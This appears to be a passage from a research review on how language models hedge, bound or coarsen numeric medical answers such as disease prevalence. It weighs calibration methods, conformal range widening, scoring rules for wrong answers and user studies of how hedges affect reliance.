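Disclaimers of this kind have become rare. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions, based on what people search for online, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 1.5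 Flash, a 2024 model that included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers.

Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements about the model's own limits as disclaimers. They did not count advice to consult a doctor, so models may still give that advice often. Disclaimers were rarest on questions about drug safety and interactions, at 2.5% across all years.

Whether a model adds a disclaimer seems to depend more on the subject of the question than on the reliability of the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about drug safety. Models interpreting mammograms added them more often as the images looked more suspicious.

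Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical reply. This might remind people to see a doctor, but a disclaimer that appears on every reply cannot distinguish wrong answers from right ones (its AUROC for errors is 0.5). Safety warnings have much the same weakness. In Sadi and colleagues' study, about 90% of answers to questions such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia contained a warning, although the same models hedged few of their factual answers.

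### Training models to match wording to confidence

Several research groups have tried to make hedges more informative by matching them to how consistently a model answers. They ask the same question many times and treat the share of replies that do not contradict an answer as the model's confidence in it. Another model then rates how sure the wording sounds, from 0 to 1. The score for one claim is

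1 − |how sure the wording sounds − the model's confidence|

The wording "The prevalence is 11%" scores about 1 for sureness. If only 40% of the model's repeated answers are consistent with that figure, the claim scores 0.4. "The prevalence is possibly 11%", with a sureness of 0.5, would score 0.9. The overall score is an average that weights all levels of confidence equally, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5.

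None of the models tested in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) expressed any uncertainty without special instructions, even on questions where their repeated answers conflicted. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models now typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Models also use the same hedge for different levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, calculated how confident 13 models were, on average, when they used each hedge. For GPT-5, these averages were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on questions from other sets. So a user who has learned what "probably" means in GPT-5's answers about history can't assume it means the same in answers about disease.

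Better instructions help to some extent. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, improved scores by up to 61% with prompts that tell a model to reflect on its confidence before answering. Training can go further. The method of Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, has four steps:

1. Ask the model each training question ten times.
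2. Work out how consistent each answer is with the others.
3. Add a matching hedge, such as "possible" for a confidence of 0.40 to 0.55 or "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90.
4. Train the model on the hedged answers.

This raised the score of the model OLMo2 13B from 0.52 to 0.78, but its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the question set. The hedges can also sound odd. When the trained model had little confidence in its answer about who directed a film, it wrote that it was "unlikely" that the person it named had directed it. A medical equivalent would be "It is unlikely that the prevalence is 11%", which a reader would probably take as a denial rather than a best guess.

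*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that trains the model to put a confidence score on each sentence. The training rewards scores that match the model's consistency and adds an extra reward when the model also correctly judges how well they match. A second model then turns the scores into hedges. The results below are averages over ten sets of questions and use a slightly different version of the score.

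| Model | Before training | After training and rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5, with special prompts | 0.61 | Not trained |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with special prompts | 0.70 | Not trained |

After training, two small models matched their wording to the consistency of their answers better than much larger models did. The training did not make them less accurate, and the improvement carried over to subjects the training questions did not cover.

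Like Farquhar and colleagues' method, this score misses errors that a model repeats every time. It also rewards the model for sounding certain about them, so the training could make such errors more persuasive.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a program that estimates how sure an answer sounds and adjusts the estimate using questions with known answers. A language model then rewrites the answer with hedges that fit the adjusted estimate. This improved calibration by up to 58% on general questions. If a model's confident answers about incidence were right only 60% of the time, the program could add hedges to all of them, but it could not pick out the wrong ones unless they already sounded less sure than the right ones.

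Training may help least with the most obscure figures. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a method for training models to state their confidence in answers about medical images. On one set of questions, the method reached an AUROC of 0.926 with one model and 0.884 with another. On the hardest set, where the models got only about one in five right, every method scored between 0.48 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. A model asked for the incidence of a very rare disease may likewise know too little to tell a good guess from a bad one.

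## Ranges and coarser answers as a middle course

A model that cannot reproduce an exact figure may still be able to approximate it, with a range such as "2% to 4%" or a coarser answer such as "1 to 10%". Either is more informative than "uncommon". The right width is hard to choose, however. When Hobor and colleagues asked eleven models for ranges with a 95% chance of containing the true value, the ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time.

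### Ranges that miss too often

Fermi questions ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people know, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, built a benchmark called FermiEval from 1,000 Fermi questions used in a school science competition. Each answer is a power of ten, such as 10¹³ (ten trillion) for the pennies. The models gave ranges between two powers of ten, so they only had to get the number of zeros roughly right.

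The main tests used small commercial models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ranges that should have contained the true answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty made little difference, for example with GPT-4o-mini.

| Coverage requested | Coverage of the ranges the model wrote | Coverage of ranges built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
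| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

GPT-4o-mini should have given wider ranges when the requested confidence level rose from 90% to 99%, but its coverage hardly changed. For the last column, the researchers took the probability the model gave to each power of ten, added up the highest probabilities until the total passed the requested level, and used the range that spanned those powers. These ranges came closer to the target, so the model's token probabilities seem to reflect uncertainty that its written ranges leave out. Bentegeac and colleagues found much the same with exam answers.

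Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model considers only some of the values it has reason to think possible each time it answers, so it leaves out the extremes whatever confidence level the user requests. They call this a "perception tunnel". The idea fits the flat coverage, but a simpler explanation is that the training text may contain mostly narrow ranges and the model may copy their typical width.

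Newer models do better, though still not well enough. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about figures reported in news articles between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 earlier articles, and were asked for ranges that would contain the answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained it 79.1% of the time, Grok 4's 76.4% and GPT-5.4's 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest rate, 61.5%. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors.

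Those news questions were about the future, so even an expert would have missed some answers, but a well-calibrated model would have widened its ranges to allow for that. Claude Opus 4.5's 90% ranges contained between 65% and 73% of the answers, depending on its reasoning effort. Coverage was much lower on the health and population statistics that Hobor and colleagues used, which already had fixed answers. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% ranges contained 42.6% of them, GPT-5.2's 20.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's 9.5%. The ability to search may explain part of the gap.

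Coverage on the news questions also depended on the size of the answer. Most models exceeded 80% coverage when the answer was between 1 and 10, but fell below 65% when it was above 100,000. A chatbot might therefore give a better range for the percentage of Americans with diabetes than for the number of them, though no study seems to have tested this by asking for the same fact both ways.

A range of "0% to 100%" contains every prevalence but is useless, so researchers look at width as well as coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges on the news questions were fairly wide and still contained only 68% of the answers. More encouragingly, all the models tended to give wider ranges where their estimates were further off. An unusually wide range is therefore some reason to check an answer, though the true value may lie outside even that range.

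### Widening the ranges by a measured amount

If a model's ranges are regularly too narrow, a developer can measure the shortfall on questions with known answers and correct for it. This is conformal adjustment, which has four steps:

1. Ask the model for ranges on a set of calibration questions whose true values are known.
2. For each question, record how far the true value lies outside the range. If it lies inside, record the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
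3. Sort these scores and find q, the score that is just large enough to cover the required share of questions.
4. Subtract q from the lower end of every new range and add q to the upper end.

For a range from L to U and a true value y, the score is

s = max(L − y, y − U)

With n calibration questions and a target coverage of c, q is the kth smallest score, where k is c × (n + 1) rounded up. For a 95% target and 99 questions, q is the 95th smallest score. The method needs at least 19 calibration questions for a 95% target and 99 for a 99% target, because with fewer, no score is large enough to guarantee the coverage.

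The score uses base-10 logarithms because prevalences run from a few per million to more than half the population. Adding a constant to a logarithm multiplies the original number, so it changes every range in proportion. Adding one percentage point instead would hardly change "40% to 50%" but would make "0.01% to 0.02%" many times wider. If a model answers "1% to 2%" and the true prevalence is 5%, the score is log 5 − log 2, or about 0.4. If the true prevalence is 1.5%, the score is about −0.12.

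Suppose q is 0.3. A new range of 1% to 2% has ends at 0 and 0.3 on the log scale. Widening it by q at each end gives −0.3 to 0.6, which converts back to about 0.5% to 4%. The adjustment halves the lower end and doubles the upper end, so a range of 10% to 20% would become 5% to 40%.

In FermiEval, this brought all the main models close to their intended coverage. For the 99% ranges, it also improved a score that combines the width of a range with a penalty for missing the answer, by about 59%. But the adjusted ranges must have been very wide. The answers and the ends of the ranges were all whole powers of ten, so q was also a whole number, and it had to be at least 1 to cover answers that the original ranges had missed. When q is 1, "1% to 10%" becomes "0.1% to 100%", which gives a patient almost no information.

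Hobor and colleagues used a version that widens each range in proportion to its original width. They divided the error of the model's best estimate by the width of its range, found q from those ratios, and set each new range to

best estimate ± q × original width

Suppose a model estimates a prevalence of 15%, with a range of 14% to 16%. The range is 2 points wide, so a q of 3 extends it to 6 points on either side of the estimate, or 9% to 21%. With a less certain range of 12% to 18%, the same q would give a range from below zero to 33%. Narrow ranges therefore stay narrower than wide ones, which helps if width is a guide to error.

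In Hobor and colleagues' tests, q was usually between 2 and 5. They describe this as expanding the ranges two to five times, but their formula applies q on both sides, which makes a range four to ten times as wide. Coverage rose close to 95% for most models and subjects. However, each q was calculated from at most 30 calibration questions, and with so few the method uses the largest ratio, so one badly missed question could set the width of every range.

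The coverage guarantee assumes that the new questions and the calibration questions are effectively random draws from the same pool. A developer who calibrated a model on diabetes, asthma and high blood pressure could not rely on the guarantee for a disease that affects three people in a million. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so ranges with 95% coverage overall might contain the true value 99% of the time for common diseases and 80% of the time for rare ones. Widening a range also doesn't improve the estimate at its center, so a model with poor knowledge ends up with ranges that are reliable but too wide to use.

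An ordinary user cannot make this adjustment in a chat, but a hospital or drug company could if it had a few hundred checked figures of the kind it wanted to ask about. It would need to repeat the work whenever the model changed.

### How many people is a model's estimate worth?

Famous figures are a poor test of whether a model can estimate, because it may have memorized them. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *OPENESTIMATE* by calculating statistics that probably nobody had published. Of their 178 statistics, 74 came from NHANES, the US health survey. Fourteen of these were statistics for all adults in the survey, such as average weight. The other 60 were for subgroups that a program defined by one, two or three randomly chosen characteristics, such as adults with diabetes and high cholesterol who take medication for depression.

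The program kept a subgroup only if its figure differed enough from the overall one, so a model could not do well just by repeating the national average. But a model could still estimate a subgroup's figure by reasoning from what it had learned, such as by adjusting the national average weight upwards for people with diabetes because they weigh more than average. Some of the 14 general figures are widely published, so memory may have helped with those.

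Each model gave its estimate as a probability distribution, a curve that assigns a likelihood to each possible value. Renda and colleagues compared the centre of the curve with an estimate from a random sample of a few people in the same subgroup. The first row of the table shows how often the estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer than the sample estimate to the true value on the health statistics. The second row shows how often combining the model's estimate with the sample was more accurate than the sample alone.

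| Comparison | 5 people sampled | 10 people | 20 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini closer than the sample | 74.3% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 37.8% |
| o4-mini plus sample closer than the sample alone | 70.4% | 65.1% | 56.6% | 50.4% |

A sample of five people is a weak baseline. If adults' weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average of five people will typically be off by about 9 kg, and the average of thirty by about 4 kg. The five-person baseline is even weaker for rare conditions, because the sample estimates started by treating every percentage as equally likely. If none of the five has a condition, the estimated prevalence is 1 in 7, or 14%. A model that answered "2%" for a condition affecting 1% of people would easily beat that estimate. With thirty people and no cases, the estimate is about 3%, which is much harder to beat.

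The model's estimate was therefore useful mainly where data were scarce. With a sample of thirty people, adding the estimate helped about as often as it hurt. The win rates also don't measure how large the errors were. Across all three subjects in the benchmark (health, jobs and company finance), most models' average errors were no smaller than those of the five-record samples.

The curves were not well calibrated either. On the health statistics, only a little over 80% of the true values fell within two standard deviations of even the best models' estimates, compared with about 95% for a well-calibrated bell curve. Although o4-mini's central estimate was usually more accurate than the five-person sample's, its whole curve scored 17% worse because its uncertainty was poorly calibrated. The other models' curves scored 35% to 176% worse than the sample's, excluding one model that misread the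 units.

All the models Renda and colleagues tested tended to overestimate, whereas Hobor and colleagues found that models guessed too low on NHANES questions. The two results may not conflict, because Hobor's finding is about percentages, while Renda and colleagues included averages such as weight and cholesterol, and the two teams tested different models. Together, the results suggest that nobody should correct a model's health figures by a fixed amount in one direction.

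On the health statistics, estimates with wider curves, meaning more uncertainty, tended to have larger errors. This did not hold reliably for jobs or company finance. Someone checking a list of a model's health estimates could reasonably start with those with the widest ranges, while treating all the ranges as too narrow. Changing the instructions, allowing more reasoning or asking for the curve in other ways made little difference to the results.

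### Keeping the part on which the answers agree

A coarser answer drops detail that the model may have guessed. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, repeatedly asked ChatGPT when a professor named Mark Bils was born. The replies included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. Each reply would count as an error because the day was wrong, even though the year was right.

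GRANOLA-EQ is a set of 12,452 questions that lists correct answers at several levels of detail, such as a town, its county and its country. The paper that introduced it also proposed a method, DRAG, that samples several answers and asks a model to state what they have in common. If the samples gave different birth dates for Mark Bils, all in 1958, the answer would be "1958".

On Google's PaLM 2-M, an older model, DRAG and an instruction to say "I don't know" each reduced wrong answers from 50% to roughly 36%. The model abstained on about 20% of questions with the instruction but only 7% with DRAG, where about 20% of its answers were correct at a coarser level. The benefit was greatest for questions about little-known people and places, which is promising for questions about rare diseases.

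Coarse answers are easier to guess. Yona and colleagues point out that a model can guess "Russia" as a birthplace from a Russian-sounding name. Similarly, "fewer than 1 in 1,000 people" would be right for most rare diseases, including ones the model knew nothing about. A correct coarse answer may show only that the model recognised the kind of thing the question was about.

DRAG gives no control over how often the coarser answer is right. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, added that control using the idea behind conformal adjustment. They sampled 100 answers to each question from a small Llama 3 model, then built sets of answers, starting with the most frequent and adding similar ones. GPT-4o wrote a statement describing each set. They then used questions with known answers to find how large the sets had to be to reach a chosen accuracy.

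Their method of building the sets would suit numbers. If the most frequent answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often than 2019, because a set of neighbouring years is easier to describe. Answers of 3%, 4% and 5% would likewise become "3% to 5%". The results can be strange with verbal answers. When the researchers trained a model to make claims less specific, it changed one man's date of birth first to "in the year 1994" and then, when they asked for more certainty, to a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate". The last version is safe because it contains almost no information. A medical equivalent would be "The prevalence is within the usual range for this type of disease".

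Long replies contain many claims, some more certain than others. The method of Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, splits a reply into single claims and asks the model how confident it is in each. It then replaces the doubtful ones with less specific versions. Suppose a reply states that a drug causes a rash in 3.2% of patients, and the model gives these confidence levels:

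| Version of the claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 3.2% of patients get a rash | 40% |
| 1 to 10% of patients get a rash | 88% |
| Some patients get a rash | 99% |

With a threshold of 85%, the method would keep the second version. Deleting doubtful claims would have removed the rash from the reply, and a patient might have concluded that the drug does not cause one. In tests with five models on factual topics such as biographies, replacing doubtful claims gave a better balance between errors and lost information than deleting them, by up to 36% on a combined measure. The method relies mainly on models' stated confidence, which was a poor guide to accuracy in the older models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested.

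### Training a model to choose the level of detail

All these methods change answers after the model has produced them, and some need dozens of samples per question. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) trained models to give the coarser answer directly. They used the births and deaths of 1,640 prominent people. For each question, they sampled 20 answers from the model and looked for the most detailed value that at least 16 of them shared. If at least 16 agreed on April 1991 but not on the day, they trained the model to answer "April 1991". If there were enough usable answers but no shared value, they trained it to answer "I don't know".

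The same rule therefore produced different training answers for each model. The smallest, LFM2.5 1.2B, got 89 exact dates and 728 centuries, while the largest, Gemma 4 31B, got 1,318 exact dates and 53 centuries. Sampling was needed only for training, and afterwards each model answered a question once, like any chatbot.

The next table shows how the training changed the models' answers to questions about dates in the lives of people they had not seen in training. "Right" includes correct answers that are coarser than the reference. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores.

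| Model | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after | No answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 13.8% | 56.0% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 29.6% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 69.5% | 61.3% | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.0% | 70.1% | 39.0% | 19.5% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 62.6% | 48.4% | 35.9% | 1.6% |

The two smallest models were wrong most of the time before training and on about one question in seven and one in ten afterward, partly because they abstained and partly because they gave less detail. Gemma's share of wrong answers fell least. It had learned to abstain on very few questions, and it often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. For example, all 20 of its sampled answers gave the chemist Harold Urey's birth year as 1898 instead of 1893, and the trained model repeated the error. Agreement between samples measures a model's consistency rather than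 its accuracy, a weakness this method shares with that of Farquhar and colleagues.

Results for places were more mixed. Ministral's wrong answers fell from 56% to 6%, but its right answers also fell, from 44% to 32%, because it abstained on most questions. Gemma's results hardly changed.

Ellinger and Groh gave more credit for more detailed answers, because counting right answers alone would reward a model for answering "the twentieth century" every time. A correct exact date earns 1 point, a correct year 0.54 and a correct century 0.18. "I don't know" earns 0, and any wrong answer loses 1. They used this scale to compare the trained models with DRAG and with a simple alternative that reduces every date to the same level of detail. For each model, they chose the level that scored best in hindsight, which was the century for LFM and the year for the rest.

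| Model | Before training | After training | Same level for every date | DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.36 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.33 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

For Ministral, and probably for Qwen, choosing the level of detail for each question worked better than any fixed level. LFM could have done as well by always naming a century, and Gemma would have done better by always naming a year. On questions about places, choosing the level for each question beat the best fixed level for all three smaller models, though DRAG did better still for Ministral and Qwen.

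These results depend on treating a wrong answer as worse than no answer. If errors carry no penalty, training slightly lowers Qwen's score on dates and lowers every model's score on places. Someone who wanted as much information as possible and planned to check it might prefer the untrained models.

On three sets of questions about other subjects, all four trained models also gave coarser answers more often where the original model had been less confident. They gave more correct answers than before training when asked about authors, spouses, owners and music labels, and Qwen's accuracy rose from 20% to 53%. But Gemma often replaced "I don't know" with a wrong answer. When Ellinger and Groh ranked correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors, an empty reply such as "an author" won more often than it lost against every model, trained or not, because it is never wrong.

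None of this shows that the method works for medical figures. More than 97% of the training answers for each model came from the questions about dates and places, and the people in those questions were famous. Dates also have natural levels of precision, since every day belongs to one month and every month to one year, while a prevalence has no such levels until someone chooses a set of bands.

### How much "1 to 10%" tells a reader

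Ellinger and Groh calculate the credit for each level from how far it narrows the possibilities:

information gain = ln(prior range ÷ remaining range) ÷ ln(prior range ÷ finest range)

The prior range is what someone would consider possible before hearing the answer, and the remaining range is what the answer leaves open. For dates, the prior range is 1,000 years, or about 365,000 days. An answer that gives only the century leaves 100 years open, which narrows the range by a factor of 10. The finest answer gives the day, which narrows it by a factor of about 365,000. The gain from the century is therefore ln 10 ÷ ln 365,000, or 0.18.

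One can also apply the formula to prevalence, although the researchers did not. Suppose a reader knows only that a disease affects between 0.001% and 100% of people, a range of five powers of ten. Assume the finest useful answer spans 0.1 powers of ten, such as 14% to 17.6%. An answer of "1 to 10%" spans one power of ten, so it scores ln 5 ÷ ln 50, or about 0.41.

| Answer | Powers of ten left open | Information gain |
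|---|---|---|
| "Under half" | 4.7 | 0.02 |
| "Under 10%" | 4 | 0.06 |
| "0.1 to 10%" | 2 | 0.23 |
| "1 to 10%" | 1 | 0.41 |
| "10 to 20%" | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| "14 to 17.6%" | 0.1 | 1 |

An answer of "1 to 10%" scores about seven times as high as "under 10%" because it also rules out rates below 1%. European drug labels use "common" for the same range.

If a wrong answer loses 1 point and a right one gains G, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + G). This threshold is 50% for the finest answer, 71% for "1 to 10%" and 98% for "under half", so a coarse answer has to be more reliable than a precise one to be worth more than "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right with a precise figure, 90% with "1 to 10%" and 99% with "under half". The expected scores are −0.40, 0.27 and 0.01, so "1 to 10%" is the best choice.

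These values depend on the choice of prior range and scale. If the prior range covered seven powers of ten, "1 to 10%" would earn 0.46. The logarithmic scale treats the step from 0.01% to 0.02% as equal to the step from 20% to 40%. That suits a question about how rare a disease is, but a hospital planning its beds would care far more about the second step. Sensitivity needs a different scale, since most useful tests have sensitivities above 50% and the difference between 90% and 99% matters a great deal.

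Fixed bands can also separate answers that nearly agree. If ten sampled answers are 9% and ten are 11%, neither "1 to 10%" nor "10 to 100%" contains the 16 out of 20 that the rule requires, so the model would have to fall back on "1 to 100%". A range fitted to the samples, such as "9 to 11%", would avoid this but would probably be too narrow without conformal adjustment.

Coarser answers may suit quantities with several correct values. For US diabetes prevalence, "10 to 20%" would include every figure in the table at the start except the 8.9% for diagnosed diabetes at all ages. A reader who needed a specific figure would still have to ask which population and definition it covered.

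## Whether a vague answer is safer than a wrong figure

A vague answer is safer than a wrong figure if it leads the reader to look the figure up. It can do more harm if the reader guesses instead, because people who read that a side effect is "rare" tend to imagine a risk many times higher than the real one. Researchers do not seem to have compared these two kinds of chatbot answer directly. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers began with "I'm not sure, but".

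### How costly a wrong answer has to be

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule in which a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ = t/(1 − t) points. It therefore takes λ right answers to make up for one wrong one.

With the counts from Zhu and colleagues, ChatGPT-3.5 has a higher score than ChatGPT-4 when

19 − 7λ > 32 − 9λ, or λ > 6.5

With the counts from Avnat and colleagues for numeric questions, Claude 3 Opus has a higher score than GPT-4 when

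8,583 − 5,422λ > 12,038 − 9,177λ, or λ > 0.92

The two thresholds differ because the extra answers differed in accuracy. ChatGPT-4 gave 13 more right answers than ChatGPT-3.5 and only 2 more wrong ones. GPT-4 gave 3,455 more right answers than Claude 3 Opus but 3,755 more wrong ones, so even a mild penalty for wrong answers cancels its advantage.

The next table gives each model's score per 100 questions. A negative score means that no answers at all would have been better.

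| λ | ChatGPT-4 (Zhu) | ChatGPT-3.5 (Zhu) | GPT-4 (Avnat) | Claude 3 Opus (Avnat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 45 | 55 | 39 |
| 1 | 55 | 29 | 13 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 | −5 | −70 | −35 |
| 10 | −138 | −121 | −362 | −207 |

ChatGPT-4's score falls below zero when λ exceeds 3.6, and ChatGPT-3.5 overtakes it only at a much higher λ. On Zhu and colleagues' questions, a user should therefore choose ChatGPT-4 when λ is below 3.6 and neither model when it is higher. On Avnat and colleagues' questions, Claude 3 Opus is the best choice when λ is between 0.92 and 1.58, and above that a user would do better with neither model.

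The threshold of 6.5 is fragile because it depends on so few replies. If the markers had judged one more of ChatGPT-4's answers wrong instead of right, the threshold would be 4, and if they had judged one fewer wrong, it would be 14. A single λ also gives all errors the same weight, so a prevalence that is 11% too high counts as much as one that is ten times too high.

### Putting a value on a vague answer

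A vague answer may be worth more or less than zero. "Rare" tells a reader that a side effect does not happen to most patients, which is useful, but it may also leave the reader with a badly wrong estimate. Let v be the value of the vague answer and p the chance that the model's figure is right. Giving the figure is the better choice when

p − (1 − p)λ > v, or p > (λ + v) ÷ (1 + λ)

| Cost of a wrong figure (λ) | Vague answer informs (v = 0.4) | Vague answer is worth nothing (v = 0) | Vague answer misleads (v = −1) |
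|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| 9 | 94% | 90% | 80% |

The percentages are the minimum chance of being right that a figure needs to be better than a vague answer. The 0.4 is about what "1 to 10%" scored on the information scale in the previous section, so it would suit a reader who knows that "common" means this on European drug labels. At the other extreme, if a vague answer does as much harm as a wrong figure, a figure with any chance of being right is better.

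### A drug-safety analyst

Suppose 40 people develop a disorder during a million person-years of taking a new drug (a million people taking it for a year each, for example). The true background rate is 2 per 100,000 person-years, so an analyst should expect 20 cases. Chance alone would produce 40 or more less than once in 10,000 times, so the drug needs investigating.

An analyst wants to know whether 40 cases of a disorder in a million people are more than expected. If a chatbot invents a background rate of 5 per 100,000, the analyst will expect 50 cases, so the 40 will look reassuring and the analyst may stop investigating. If the chatbot says only that the disorder is "rare", the analyst has no rate to use and has to find a source.

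The invented rate does not have to be far off to cause this mistake. If the company investigates whenever cases reach 1.5 times the expected number, a background rate of 2.7 per 100,000, which is about a third too high, is enough to hide the problem. A range would be safer than a single wrong figure, since "1 to 10 per 100,000" gives between 10 and 100 expected cases and the analyst can see that the question is still open.

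### A patient deciding whether to stop a drug

Suppose a drug prevents a heart attack in 20 of every 1,000 people who take it and causes serious muscle damage in 1. A patient who considers the two equally bad should keep taking it. A chatbot tells this patient that the muscle damage is "rare". (On the European scale, 1 in 1,000 is just inside the "uncommon" band, but few people would object to "rare".) If the patient takes "rare" to mean 10%, the average lay reading, the drug seems to harm 100 people for every 20 it helps, and stopping looks sensible.

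A wrong figure might have helped this patient more than the vague answer. "About 3 in 1,000" is three times too high and any grader would mark it wrong, but it still leads to the right decision. The figure would have to be more than 20 times too high to change that decision. If the figure is too low, such as "1 in 100,000", the risk is instead that the patient may ignore early muscle pain.

It is unclear how often patients stop treatment for this reason. In the trials that Büchter and colleagues pooled, reading "rare" instead of a number made people only slightly less willing to take the drug. Many people may overestimate a risk but give it little weight when deciding.

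A patient told "rare" also has a less useful source to turn to. The analyst can search the published studies, but the leaflet in the patient's medicine box may use the same word.

### How people act on hedged answers

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment on hedging. In it, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from an invented AI search engine, based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot, and a fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could use other sources. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was personal in one group ("I'm not sure, but") and impersonal in the other ("It's not clear, but").

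| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Personal hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Personal hedges made people less likely to follow the AI and more likely to be right. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw personal hedges still did worse than people who had no AI answers. Personal hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, with a willingness score of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw AI answers without hedges.

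Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. The hedges still helped because half of the answers were wrong and extra doubt was often warranted, but they might not help with a more accurate AI. Within the group that saw personal hedges, a hedge raised people's accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 4 when the AI was right. At those rates, hedging at random helps only if roughly 30% or more of the answers are wrong. This estimate is rough, and the comparison between groups shows no loss of accuracy on the questions the AI got right.

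The wording of a hedge greatly affects how often people rely on an AI's answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the listed percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

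A hedged answer is of little use to people who have nowhere else to look. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. Hedges lowered people's confidence. When the researchers kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's token probabilities, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, and when they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

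Longer explanations had the opposite effect to hedges, raising people's confidence in an answer without helping them spot errors. A wrong prevalence figure followed by a paragraph about risk factors may therefore be more persuasive than the figure alone.

### Confidence scores, warnings and everyday use

Numerical confidence scores have been less successful than hedging in words. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw uncertainty scores for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word. None of the scores made people significantly more accurate.

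Some of the scores changed people's behaviour in unwanted ways. People who saw a score for each word agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no scores (73.0% compared with 67.4%). People who saw a score for each step opened the AI's links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They seem to have used the scores as a substitute for checking. Their checking was better targeted, though, since they searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

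Warnings have a similar weakness. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each made people rely less on wrong advice in at least some conditions, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Implied advice is the closest of the three to a vague answer, and its result suggests that withholding a figure may make people trust the model less when it is right as well as when it is wrong.

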